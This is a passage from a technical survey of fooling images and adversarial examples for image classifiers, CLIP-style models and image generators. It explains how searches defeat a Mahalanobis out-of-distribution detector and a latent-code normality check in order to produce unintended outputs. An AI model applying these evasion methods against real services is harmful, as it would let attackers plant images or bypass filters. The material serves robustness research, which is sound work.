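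For ViT-B/16, 3.62% of a 224 × 224 image is about 1,800 scattered pixels on a black background. The median for this network passed 95% after 13,700 queries. It was the easiest of the three to fool with unstructured noise, although it is the most accurate and most recent.

Some failures don't show in the medians. SPOOF's mean confidence was 99.41% on ViT-B/16 but only 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, so it fell short of high confidence for a sizeable minority of classes on those two models. With the 2014 settings, the direct search fooled 65.40% of AlexNet's classes even though half of all classes ended below 25.89% confidence. An image can evidently count as fooling the classifier without high confidence, probably whenever the target class is the top prediction.

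SPOOF worked best when it started from a black canvas, slightly less well from a white one and worst from random pixels, where ResNet-50 was hardest to fool.

### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make both of their networks resist fooling images by retraining them with such images in a class of their own. For MNIST, they added 6,000 CPPN images as an eleventh class, retrained the network, evolved new images against it and added those too. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

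On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 images lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class. It had learned what CPPN images look like, including those that depict something. Retraining probably failed on MNIST because CPPN patterns are harder to tell apart from pen strokes than from photographs.

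Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 training images for the extra class. This clearly helped in only one case, the extended direct search on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. The same search still reached 99.95% on ViT-B/16. The CPPN search dropped from 90.81% to 83.97% on AlexNet but rose from 51.62% to 60.05% on ResNet-50. SPOOF reached at least 97.24% on all three retrained networks, using three times as many queries as before.

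They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they retrained only the final layer and left the features unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, which may be why they saw a much larger drop on ImageNet.

Training can also lower confidence on unfamiliar images without an extra class, but the result depends heavily on which images are used. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, but noise with one added gradient step still fooled it. Hein and colleagues brought confidence on optimised noise close to the 10% minimum by running a search during training. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *CODEs*, came close without a search. They spliced together pieces of photographs from different classes and used a generative network to make the results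 look more natural. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be uncertain about these images had an average confidence of 15.8% on optimised noise.

By contrast, a classifier trained to be uncertain about a huge collection of unrelated photographs still assigned 100% confidence to optimised noise, although its confidence on unfamiliar photographs was mostly near 10%. The spliced images also had limits, since average confidence was 54.4% when the search began near real photographs instead of noise.

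### Photographs that keep their label far from where they started

A search can also start from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and move far from it while keeping the label. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that such images are spread widely through the input space, not only near the data. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested whether people or other networks could still recognise them.

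Each step of the search changes the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the original label. If the image is then less than a chosen distance from the photograph, the method moves it out to that distance. When the distance is large, the result is in effect a fooling image for the photograph's class.

On CIFAR-10, the largest distance was 16, or a typical change of 0.29 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. ResNet-18, the network under attack, still gave every image its original label with almost 100% confidence. Borji kept only images whose label stayed the same, but the search produced such an image in nearly all cases. VGG-11, a separately trained network, gave 48.5% of the images their original label.

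Any change of that size might make an image hard to recognise, so as a control Borji added random noise of the same overall size to each photograph. VGG-11 recognised only 14.5% of the noisy photographs. The optimised change was thus less destructive than noise, presumably because the search had preserved or added some evidence for the label that both networks use.

This ordering reversed on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The judge there was CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. At the largest distance, CLIP recognised 33% of the optimised images and 61% of those with matched noise. In both experiments the attacked network remained confident while other judges did not, but only the CIFAR-10 result suggests that the search leaves more of the object visible than noise does.

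In a pilot, five people also sorted the CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes or answered "cannot tell". They were right on 85% of the untouched photographs. At distance 16, they were right on 8% of the optimised images and answered "cannot tell" for 83%. The 8% is based on only 12 judgements (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%), and the study is too small to separate optimised images from matched noise. But the upper end of the interval is well below VGG-11's 48.5%, so using a second network in place of a person seems to overestimate human accuracy at this distance.

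About 97% of the MNIST images, 36% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the ImageNet photographs kept their label on a different network. Borji attributes the decline to task complexity, but the three tests also used different networks, image sizes and distances. The 2014 results only partly fit this trend. A larger share of ImageNet images than MNIST images kept the same top label on a second network, but the share that both networks labelled with at least 99% confidence was higher for MNIST.

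Adversarial training did not stop the large-distance search. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to mislead a network, so that the network learns to ignore such changes. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 45% of slightly altered images correctly, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, but the search still succeeded against it every time. This makes sense because adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same label for images near the training images, but does not teach it to lower its confidence far from them.

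### Can a detector catch them?

One can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs instead of changing the classifier. Borji tested three kinds of detector on the CIFAR-10 images, setting each threshold so that the detector would mistakenly flag about 5% of ordinary photographs.

The simplest detector flags an image when its highest class probability is low. The second uses the energy score, which is calculated from the logits a₁ … a_K:

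energy = −ln(exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

Both detectors flagged 0% of the optimised images. The search raises the probability of one class, which directly pushes the probability-based score towards "familiar". It also tends to increase a logit, which lowers the energy and so pushes the energy score towards "familiar" too.

The third detector looks at the features φ in the network's last hidden layer and calculates their Mahalanobis distance d from the training examples of a class:

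d² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around that average. A deviation counts more in directions where the training features hardly vary. This detector flagged 100% of the optimised images, compared with 70% of photographs of house numbers, which are unfamiliar to the network.

The detector flagged all of the images even at distance 1, where people in the pilot still recognised 88% of them. It therefore seems to respond to traces of the search rather than to the loss of meaning. Its detection rate also depends on the network, since it caught at most half of the images made against a small vision transformer. Another detector, which compares the direction of an image's features with those of the nearest training examples, flagged none of the images made against ResNet-18.

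The Mahalanobis detector failed when Borji added its distance to the quantity that the search minimises, with a weight of 0.001. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, while every image kept its label and stayed just as far from the photographs. A detector fitted to a separate set of data failed in the same way, so an attacker does not need the exact detector in use. One variant seemed to withstand the attack, but it also flagged 77% of ordinary photographs. Its threshold had been set on the same data used to fit the detector.

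Other detectors also fail on optimised inputs. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tests detectors on images altered by a gradient search. Each detector's score is how often it ranks an altered image as less familiar than an ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, four recent detectors scored between 0.12% and 0.21%, meaning they ranked almost every altered image as more familiar than the ordinary ones. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that adversarial training of the classifier alone cannot solve this, and that training must include attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

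### Models that combine images and text

Among models that handle text, the closest equivalent to the 2014 search is an attack on CLIP. CLIP turns an image and a caption into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The maximum score is 1, but well-matched pairs usually score only about 0.3. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for single images that score higher than that with many captions at once. The search maximises the lowest score among the target captions.

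Gradient ascent on the pixels produced an unrecognisable image that scored about 0.54 for the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Another such image, targeted at 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes.

Freiberger and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search over latent codes of 3,136 numbers, using the decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to turn the codes into images. The resulting image outscored 97.92% of the photographs. This search did less well than the pixel search despite many more iterations, which they attribute to the narrower range of images the decoder can produce and to the lack of gradients.

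These scores differ from a classifier's confidence, because an image that matches every caption about equally well would not receive a high softmax probability for any of them. The danger is in image search, where a single planted picture could come first for many different queries. Shifting CLIP's image and caption vectors closer together reduced the success of existing fooling images to about 3% or less, but images found by new searches against the modified model still outscored 39% to 63% of photographs. Two later models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

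No published study appears to have run a search of this kind against a current multimodal chat model and measured its confidence. In the closest study, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace Picbreeder's human users and select CPPN images over many generations. When they prompted it with many different personalities, 10–20% of the published images were dense patterns that nobody could interpret. The researchers liken these to adversarial attacks, but the model was choosing images that suited its instructions, and nobody measured how confidently it would have labelled them.

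Other tests of multimodal models replace the image with a meaningless one that has not been optimised. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) allowed models to answer "unknown". Under heavy noise, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so 81% of the time and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did so 78% of the time, while a smaller Qwen3 model and a LLaVA model never did. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every X-ray with the same noise image. LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of its correct answers, while Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 840 times. A model that keeps its answers when the image is replaced with noise may be ignoring the image, which is a different failure from seeing an object in noise.

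### How often such images occur without a search

These searches show that meaningless images classified with high confidence exist for nearly every class and can be found quickly. A SPOOF run covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes took between 0.2 and 1.7 hours on one type of graphics processor. But each result is the best of thousands of attempts, so a median confidence of 99% does not measure how often such an image would occur by chance.

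Estimating how often a classifier confidently accepts meaningless images requires drawing images without regard to the network's response. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with Gaussian noise and found the errors concentrated in a few classes. Of the noise images mistaken for digits, 45.3% were classified as fives and none as eights. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of noise. The MNIST classifier that Hein and colleagues tested was much less confident on noise within the normal pixel range.

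Neither kind of noise resembles what a camera or a user usually supplies. The search results are a fair guide to what a determined attacker could achieve against a service that accepts uploads from strangers. Tests on blurred, rotated or unfamiliar photographs are more relevant to a camera on a production line. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on such photographs usually moved towards a cautious average.

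## What image generators produce at and beyond the edge of their latent space

A generator's failures on unfamiliar codes are easier to see than a classifier's because its output is an image. Researchers have tested generators by moving codes away from the prior and by searching for codes that reproduce images from outside the training domain. Some of the results seem to conflict. One face generator kept producing faces when given kinds of code it had never received, while another reproduced a car.

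### Codes that are too long or too short

Leśniak and colleagues trained a DCGAN, an early type of convolutional GAN, on small photographs of celebrities, using codes that normally had 100 numbers. Codes much farther from the origin than those in training gave unrealistic images. The researchers suggest a cause but did not test it. The generator uses ReLU in every layer except the last, which uses tanh to squeeze each number into the range from −1 to 1. A code far from the origin leads to very large positive or negative numbers just before the tanh, through the same growth that makes a ReLU classifier overconfident far along a ray. The tanh turns them into values close to −1 or 1, the darkest and brightest values a colour channel can have, so the image becomes strongly saturated.

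In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the code by ten multiplies every input to the tanh by ten. Suppose the inputs for one pixel's red, green and blue channels are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the tanh turns them into 186, 153 and 115, a muted tan. If the code is ten times as long, the inputs are 5, 2 and −1, and the pixel becomes 255, 250 and 30, a bright yellow. The shading disappears, but each channel stays on the same side of mid-grey, so a rough outline of the picture can survive. In a network with biases, the biases do not grow with the code, so units switch on and off as the code gets longer, and the layout can change.

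There is less agreement about the centre of the latent space, where codes sampled from a Gaussian prior almost never fall. In *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) drew straight lines between codes on opposite sides of the centre. They called the images along these lines "garbage", and the results got worse with more dimensions. The discriminator's average score also dropped sharply near the middle, but this is weak evidence because the discriminator had not been trained on images from the centre either.

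Leśniak and colleagues tried to reproduce this failure and mostly could not. Their generator did produce faces near the centre, but only late in training. The faces were less varied than usual and, when the codes had 200 numbers, noisy. They suspect that earlier failures came from stopping training too soon or from weak architectures. Both groups judged the images by eye, though Kilcher and colleagues also used discriminator scores.

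Images from codes close to zero vary little because the generator is continuous, which keeps them all close to the image for the zero code. That image depends only on the biases, and without them it would be a uniform grey. The biases of this generator must therefore encode something like a typical face. Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers, whose outputs depended mostly on the biases when the input signal was weak.

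Leśniak and colleagues also trained a generator on codes whose last 50 numbers were always zero, then gave it codes in which only those 50 numbers varied. The weights on those inputs had received no gradient during training, so they presumably still had their random starting values. The generator nevertheless produced sensible faces. When the researchers tripled the 50 numbers and added them to an ordinary code, the images could become unrealistic. The later layers apparently turn a wide range of signals into faces, as long as the signals are not too large. The researchers credit the architecture and the training algorithm, but say they cannot explain the effect.

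Generative models other than GANs also fail far from the prior. In *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models*, Duff, Campbell and Ehrhardt (2021) trained an autoencoder, a VAE and a GAN with the same generator architecture on two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of drawings of a circle and a rectangle. Codes far from a standard Gaussian produced images that did not resemble the training data.

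Long codes can produce failed images even when they come from the prior. Leśniak and colleagues also trained generators with a Cauchy prior, which occasionally produces very large values. Some of the samples were failed images, because training included too few codes of that size for the generator to learn to handle them.

### StyleGAN's intermediate space and truncation

Changing the length of StyleGAN's first code has no effect. Before the code z enters the mapping network, the model rescales it to a fixed length:

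z → √512 · z / ‖z‖

The codes z and 10z therefore give the same image. Only the direction of z matters, and all directions are equally likely, so Wulff and Torralba describe z as uniformly distributed on a hypersphere. To leave the usual range of codes, one has to change the intermediate vector w that the mapping network outputs. Researchers call the space of these vectors W, and the larger space with a separate vector for each of the 18 layers W+.

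Users of StyleGAN often move w in the opposite direction, towards the average vector w̄:

w̃ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation multiplies a latent code's whole departure from the average by a factor ψ, rather than cutting off large values. Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, 0.5 halves the distance from the average, and 0 always gives the average face. Wulff and Torralba found that truncation removed almost all visible artefacts, but also made faces more frontal, lighting flatter, facial hair rarer and skin lighter. As with DCGAN's short codes, the images remained realistic but became more alike.

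The codes that produced the artefacts were valid draws from the fitted Gaussian, but they had unusually large values in the directions in which codes vary most. Wulff and Torralba therefore compressed only the values above a threshold, so that a value three times the threshold shrinks to about 2.1 times the threshold. This changed the identity of the faces less than truncation did when the two methods were compared at equal Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones.

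Harada, Aihara and Sakai (2023), in *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images*, studied movement away from the average. They drew 1,000 starting codes, gave each a random direction, and moved w in a straight line for 500 steps. The images lost their photorealism.

They then limited each step using the mapping network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to z. Its singular vectors give the directions in which w responds to small changes in z, and its singular values give the strength of each response. The method allows long steps in directions with a strong response and only short steps in directions with a weak one. It kept images photorealistic for all 500 steps in models trained on landscapes, butterflies, faces, paintings and cats. When the researchers optimised images for an aesthetic score, the images gradually lost realism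 under ordinary optimisation but not under the restricted version.

When Harada and colleagues doubled the maximum step size, image quality worsened for about 50 steps and then slowly recovered. They take this as a sign that the codes had left the trained region and returned. However, every update ends by computing w from a new z, so w is always a vector that the mapping network can produce. The poor images more likely came from vectors that it rarely produces. The researchers also saw some unrealistic images with the normal limit.

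### Diffusion latents

The common rule of thumb that −3 to 3 is the normal range applies to a single number in a diffusion model's starting noise, not to the whole grid. A standard Gaussian falls outside this range only 0.27% of the time, but Stable Diffusion starts a 512 × 512 image from 16,384 numbers, so an ordinary draw contains about 44 values beyond ±3 and about one beyond ±4. Fewer than one draw in 10¹⁹ would have every value within ±3.

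The rule has even less basis for the finished grid, because its values need not follow a Gaussian. DCGAN's mechanism for saturation also does not apply directly to Stable Diffusion, because the decoder normalises its features shortly before the output, so they cannot keep growing in proportion to the grid's values.

Mild saturation can occur even without extreme values. A latent diffusion model's decoder learns from grids that an encoder made from real images, but in use it receives grids from the generator. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (Lei, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared 10,000 grids of each kind for DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

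One test was to decode each latent grid and encode the result again, on the assumption that a grid unlike anything the encoder produces would change a lot. The squared change was 1.7% of the grid's squared length for encoded images and 1.6% for generated ones. A detector that used this change to tell generated grids from encoded ones scored 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small network given the grids themselves scored 0.96. Generated grids therefore seem to lie as close as encoded ones to what the encoder can produce, but some kinds of grid are too common among them and others too rare.

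The difference shows in the colours. The table compares real photographs with images that two decoders made from the model's generated grids.

| | Real photographs | Original decoder | Retrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average saturation | 0.323 | 0.375 | 0.324 |
| Pixels clipped at the bright end | 4.8% | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| Pixels clipped at the dark end | 1.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% |

Lei and colleagues retrained the decoder so that images from generated grids matched real photographs more closely as a group, while keeping its output for encoded photographs almost unchanged. The retraining lowered DiT-XL/2's FID from 2.30 to 2.13, where lower is better. It corrected colour and texture but could not repair wrong shapes or add variety. A decoder trained to tolerate random noise in its grids brought no improvement, so the generator's errors do not seem to resemble random noise.

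Somewhat oversaturated colours therefore do not prove that a code was off-prior. The comparison does not separate every possible cause, because the decoder and sampling settings can also affect colour.

### Searching for images from another domain

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, asked whether a user could make a generator produce something its owner never intended, such as an offensive picture. They imagined a website that checks each submitted latent code before running the generator on it, so the attacker's code has to look ordinary.

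For a target image x, they searched for the code z that minimises

L(z) = d(x, G(z)) + ρ(z)

Here d is the mean squared difference between the colour values of the two images. The penalty ρ keeps the code looking ordinary:

ρ(z) = ω₁(m₁ − 0)² + ω₂(m₂ − 1)² + ω₃(m₃ − 0)² + ω₄(m₄ − 3)²

The terms m₁, m₂, m₃ and m₄ are the averages of the first, second, third and fourth powers of the numbers in the code. The values 0, 1, 0 and 3 are their expected values for a standard Gaussian, and the weights ω set how much each term counts. Because m₂ equals ‖z‖²/d, where d here is the number of coordinates, the second term also keeps the code's length near that of the Gaussian shell.

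The 128 target images showed handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes and objects from classes not in CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions by DCGANs with a Gaussian prior, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Generator's training data | 100 numbers per code | 256 numbers | 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.0106 | 0.0051 | 0.0037 |
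| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.0186 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 |
| MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.0631 | 0.0529 | 0.0437 |

For the CIFAR-10 generator, the typical error in a colour value fell from 0.10 to 0.06 as the code grew from 100 to 512 numbers, because a longer code gives the search more ways to adjust the image. At 512 numbers, the mean squared error was 0.0037 with the penalty for unusual codes and 0.0027 without it, so the penalty reduced accuracy somewhat but did not prevent the attack.

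All of these codes passed the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether a set of numbers could have come from a given distribution and gives extra weight to extreme values. The researchers set the test to reject 5% of genuine codes. The chance that 128 genuine codes would all pass is about 0.14%, so the optimised codes were suspiciously regular as a group. A website that checks one code at a time would not detect this. The test also does not account for the order of the numbers, although the generator treats each position differently.

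The attack still worked when Pasquini and colleagues fixed the generator's class. They trained conditional generators, which take a class label as well as a code, and found a code for every target under every class. The reconstructions were less accurate, with an error of 0.0091 for CIFAR-10 when the codes had 512 numbers.

The generator trained on coloured digits failed to reproduce the targets at any code length. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in its training images. The error fell as variety increased across the three datasets, though three are few for a trend. Variety is also not enough by itself, since GANs with a residual architecture resisted the attack even when trained on CIFAR-10.

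### How a face model reproduces a car

How well StyleGAN can reconstruct an image depends on the latent space used for the search. Abdal and colleagues first searched W, where one vector of 512 numbers controls all the layers, and did not get reasonable reconstructions. They got the face model to reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings by searching W+, which has a separate vector for each of the 18 layers, or 9,216 numbers in total. In ordinary use, one vector controls both the coarse structure and the fine detail of a face, but in W+ separate vectors can control them.

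When Abdal and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the reconstructions were poor. Training on faces had therefore produced something useful for drawing cars, probably general features such as edges, textures and colour gradients. This doesn't mean the model had learned anything about cars.

The result also depended on how the search measured similarity. The successful version compared both pixels and features from VGG-16, an image classifier. When the search compared only pixels, the reconstructions of cars and paintings drifted towards the average face. Changing the objective was therefore enough to move the outputs back towards the training domain, even with the same generator and latent space.

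Codes in StyleGAN's W+ space can represent incomplete faces. When Abdal and colleagues erased the nose or mouth from photographs, the model reproduced the damage instead of filling in the missing part. StyleGAN was trained on photographs of centred, upright faces, and it had more difficulty with an intact face that was out of position. When the researchers moved a face 140 pixels to the right, the reconstruction was poor, and the face's code lay 49 units from the average code, compared with about 31 for a normally placed face.

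### What lies between two such images

Once a model has reproduced two images, such as a cat and a car, weighted averages of their codes produce images in between. Abdal and colleagues generated these intermediate images for pairs from different classes and saw the contours of human faces in them. They suggest that the early layers still produce a face-like structure, which the later layers cover until it is unrecognisable.

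Another of their experiments fits this idea. They combined the vectors for the first nine layers from one image with those for the last nine from another. Colours and textures came from the second image, as expected. Shapes should have come from the first image, but those of non-face images were not well preserved. Much of the information about the shape of a car must therefore have been in the later layers.

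There is also a simple geometric reason for faces to return. If the departures of the cat and the car from the average code, about 71 and 83 units, are at right angles, their midpoint is

½ · √(71² + 83²) ≈ 55

units from the average. Blending therefore cancels part of each departure and brings the code closer to the region of faces. This would happen even if neither original image had a hidden face underneath.

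Other researchers did not see faces return. Wulff and Torralba report that the images between a car and a face are usually noise. Pasquini and colleagues used a progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, trained on photos of celebrities. On a path from an ordinary face to a handwritten digit, the hair and a reflection on the forehead gradually deformed into the digit. No face appeared on a path between two off-domain images.

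These accounts involve different models, latent spaces and pairs of images, and none of the researchers counted how often faces appeared. Face structure can return between two off-domain images, but not reliably.

### An autoencoder that returns to its training data

In *AI-Driven Performance-to-Design Generation and Optimization of Marine Propellers*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite behaviour in a VAE trained on ship propellers. They described each propeller by 162 numbers, which give six features of the blade, such as its width and pitch, at 27 distances from the hub. The VAE compressed these into a code of 64 numbers. When they gave it propellers from a design family that was not in the training data, the reconstructions moved towards the families it was trained on. They showed this shift in plots but did not report its size.

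A shortage of code dimensions is unlikely to be the cause. Chen and colleagues generated their 20,000 training designs from about 30 expert designs. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the expert designs varied, then drew new designs along those directions. Thirty examples can vary in at most 29 independent directions, so a code of 64 numbers was more than large enough. But the training designs varied only in those directions, so the VAE was never trained to preserve differences in any others.

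The reconstruction also depends on whether an encoder produces the code. Abdal's and Pasquini's teams searched for each code, adjusting it over many steps by comparing the output with the target. The propeller VAE computed each code in a single pass, using an encoder trained only on familiar designs. Abdal and colleagues had rejected encoders because encoders usually generalise poorly beyond their training data. Searching over the propeller codes might have found a better reconstruction, but Chen and colleagues did not report such a search.

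Another result in the same paper suggests that the decoder was not the main limit. A diffusion model that generated codes for a VAE decoder produced designs much more varied than the experts'. The average distance of a design from the centre of its group was 19.6 for four-bladed propellers and 23.8 for five-bladed ones, compared with 6.6 for the expert designs. In hydrodynamic simulations, the generated propellers still came close to the requested thrust and efficiency.

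A short code can still limit what a generator produces when the training data needs all of it. Duff and colleagues trained a VAE with ten numbers per code on drawings of a circle and a rectangle. The positions and sizes of the two shapes already take up seven numbers. They then tried to use noisy, tomography-like measurements to reconstruct drawings that had an added bright spot. They recovered the spot by allowing a small correction to the generator's output.

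### What a generator can reach and what it makes likely

Duff and colleagues list properties that a generator used to reconstruct images should have. It should be able to produce every image that resembles the training data and no others, and it should turn likely codes into likely images. The face model that reproduces cars can produce images unlike its training data, but it can still turn likely codes into likely images, because ordinary sampling produces faces.

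GAN training encourages this split. The discriminator receives only images made from codes drawn from the prior, so it never directly penalises what the generator does with other codes. Even the Gaussian shell is far too large for training to cover. With 512 numbers per code, fewer than one random draw in 10³⁰ falls within 60 degrees of any direction chosen in advance. A code can therefore pass every test for being typical and still lie in a region that will never be sampled, during training or afterwards. This explains how the codes found by Pasquini and colleagues can look normal while producing images that the generator would almost never make by chance.

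Images from the edge of a latent space reflect the training domain most clearly when nobody chose the code to match a target, as with DCGAN's short codes, or when a learned encoder produced it, as with the propellers. Images from very long codes mainly reflect how the network's layers respond to large numbers. A free search in a large space mainly reproduces its target, although traces of the training domain can reappear when someone blends two results or uses a cruder measure of similarity.

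A picture of a car from a face generator shows that some latent code produces such an image, not that the generator has learned to generate pictures of cars. To find out which images a generator is likely to produce, one has to draw codes from its prior and count how often each kind of image appears.

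## How much accuracy classifiers lose when latent codes are perturbed

Software testers use image generators to look for a classifier's errors. They draw a latent code from the prior or encode a real photograph, then perturb the code, decode it and run the classifier on the resulting image. If the label changes, they record an error. The classifier's accuracy under perturbation is the share of these images that it still labels correctly.

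Attacks on pixels usually produce changes that look like noise. A small change to a latent code can rotate a face or thicken a pen stroke, which is closer to the variation a classifier encounters in use. The drawback is that the result also depends on the generator. If the generator fails and produces a picture of something else, the test can count this as the classifier's error.

### Random and chosen movements

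Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) formally defined this design in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*. Let z be a code, G the generator, f the classifier and y the class the image should show. The baseline is the probability that f(G(z)) = y when z is unperturbed. They call it latent generation accuracy when z comes from the prior, and latent reconstruction accuracy when z comes from an encoder. For most of their tests, they trained a separate generator for each class so that y is known in advance.

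A random movement adds noise and then shrinks the result:

z′ = (z + ε · n) / √(1 + ε²)

Here n is a fresh draw from the prior and ε sets the amount of noise. Adding εn raises the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 1 + ε², and dividing by √(1 + ε²) brings it back to 1. The perturbed code is therefore as typical of the prior as the original for any ε.

A chosen movement starts from the shortened code z₁ = z/√(1 + ε²) and looks for a step Δ that minimises the lead of the right class:

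a_y(G(z₁ + Δ)) − (the largest a_j(G(z₁ + Δ)) among the other classes), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ√d

The a's are the classifier's scores, and a negative lead means an error. A typical code has length √d, so setting ρ to 0.1 allows steps up to a tenth of that length. Accuracy is now the share of images for which the search finds no step that causes an error. The search can miss errors, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than reported.

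Random steps are often harmless even when they are more than four times as long as the shortest chosen steps that cause an error. With ε = 0.5, a random step is about 0.45 times as long as a typical code. For one image, an ordinary classifier correctly labelled 82.5% of such noisy versions, although it had misclassified the image without noise. On faces and scenes, the shortest chosen steps that caused an error averaged only about 0.1.

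### The first accuracy figures

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021) published fuller results in the journal version of their paper. They tested small classifiers that identified handwritten digits (MNIST), the sex of people in celebrity photographs (CelebA), and whether a picture showed a bedroom or a church (LSUN). They also tested a few ready-made ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary classifiers with ε = 0.5. The longest permitted step was 0.3 times the length of a typical code for MNIST and 0.1 times for the others.

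| Dataset | Real test images | Generated, code not moved | Generated, chosen step | Reconstructed, code not moved | Reconstructed, chosen step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.6% | 45.4% | 99.2% | 47.3% |
| CelebA | 97.6% | 98.3% | 16.7% | 98.4% | 33.8% |
| LSUN | 98.4% | 98.9% | 24.4% | 96.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-18) | 64.2% | 77.9% | 33.2% | not tested | not tested |

On ImageNet, the classifier was more accurate on generated images than on real ones. The difference was even larger for AlexNet, which scored 49.5% on real images and 72.1% on generated ones. Buzhinsky and colleagues had shortened the latent codes by a quarter to improve the images, which probably made them more typical of their class and easier to recognise. Accuracy on generated images can therefore overstate a classifier's accuracy on real images as well as understate it.

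Training classifiers to resist pixel noise did not make them more robust to changes in the latent code. On CelebA, classifiers trained on visibly noisy photographs withstood pixel changes about four times as large as ordinary classifiers did, but the average latent step needed to cause an error was slightly shorter (0.088 against 0.095). Classifiers that were more accurate on clean images tended to withstand larger latent steps.

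The classifiers are only partly responsible for the low accuracy figures. About half of the shortest successful steps on CelebA produced faces with visible artefacts, even though the new codes, being shorter, had a higher density under the prior than the originals. The generator had trained on codes of a single length, so a code shortened by 10.6% was already outside its training domain. But images improved when the search started from codes 29% too short, which suggests that length alone did not cause the artefacts. Shorter codes tend to produce more average faces, which may leave the search less to exploit. On MNIST, the steps were large enough to reach parts of the latent space that the generators had not been trained on.

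The researchers also warn that a changed label does not prove a mistake, because a generated person has no actual sex to check the label against.

### Errors that stay on the data manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already tried to separate the two kinds of failure. They assume that real images lie on a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Changing a decoder's latent code moves its output along this surface. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image on the surface that the classifier misclassifies.

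To find one, they encode an image as z and search for the change ζ that most increases the classifier's training loss L:

maximise L(f(G(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

For one dataset they could be sure of the generator because it was not a learned network. They drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them with exact formulas. The code consisted of the settings of these transformations. Typeface and letter stayed fixed during the search, so nearly every error had to be the classifier's. (An H turned on its side does look like an I with serifs.)

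The search still found errors, though less easily than an attack on pixels did. This is the cleanest evidence that classifiers fail on images a working generator could produce. When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test errors and on-manifold errors fell together. They conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors that a search has found. Attacks on pixels, however, left the manifold almost at right angles, and more training data hardly reduced their success. The results on faces by Buzhinsky's team fit this account, since latent robustness rose with clean accuracy there too.

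Learned generators gave less certain results. Stutz and colleagues trained one for each class of handwritten characters, clothes and faces. Some changes to the images made sense, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

Their definition states what has to hold for an error to count. The classifier must give the wrong label, f(x) ≠ y, while the true probability of the original class remains the highest:

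p(y | x) > p(y′ | x) for every other class y′

If a search turns a 5 into a 6 and the classifier answers "6", the classifier is right. Nobody knows p for photographs, and a generator trained on one class can still produce something that looks like another, so in practice a person has to look at the image to check the label. The person may find that the object has changed or vanished. This also happened in Borji's large-distance searches, but there the classifier kept the old label.

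### What people see in the test images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators. Every image had caused a classifier to change its answer. The originals were handwritten fives, house numbers showing a five (SVHN) and ImageNet pizzas. Each generator produced 100 images per digit task and 20 pizza images, and two people judged each image.

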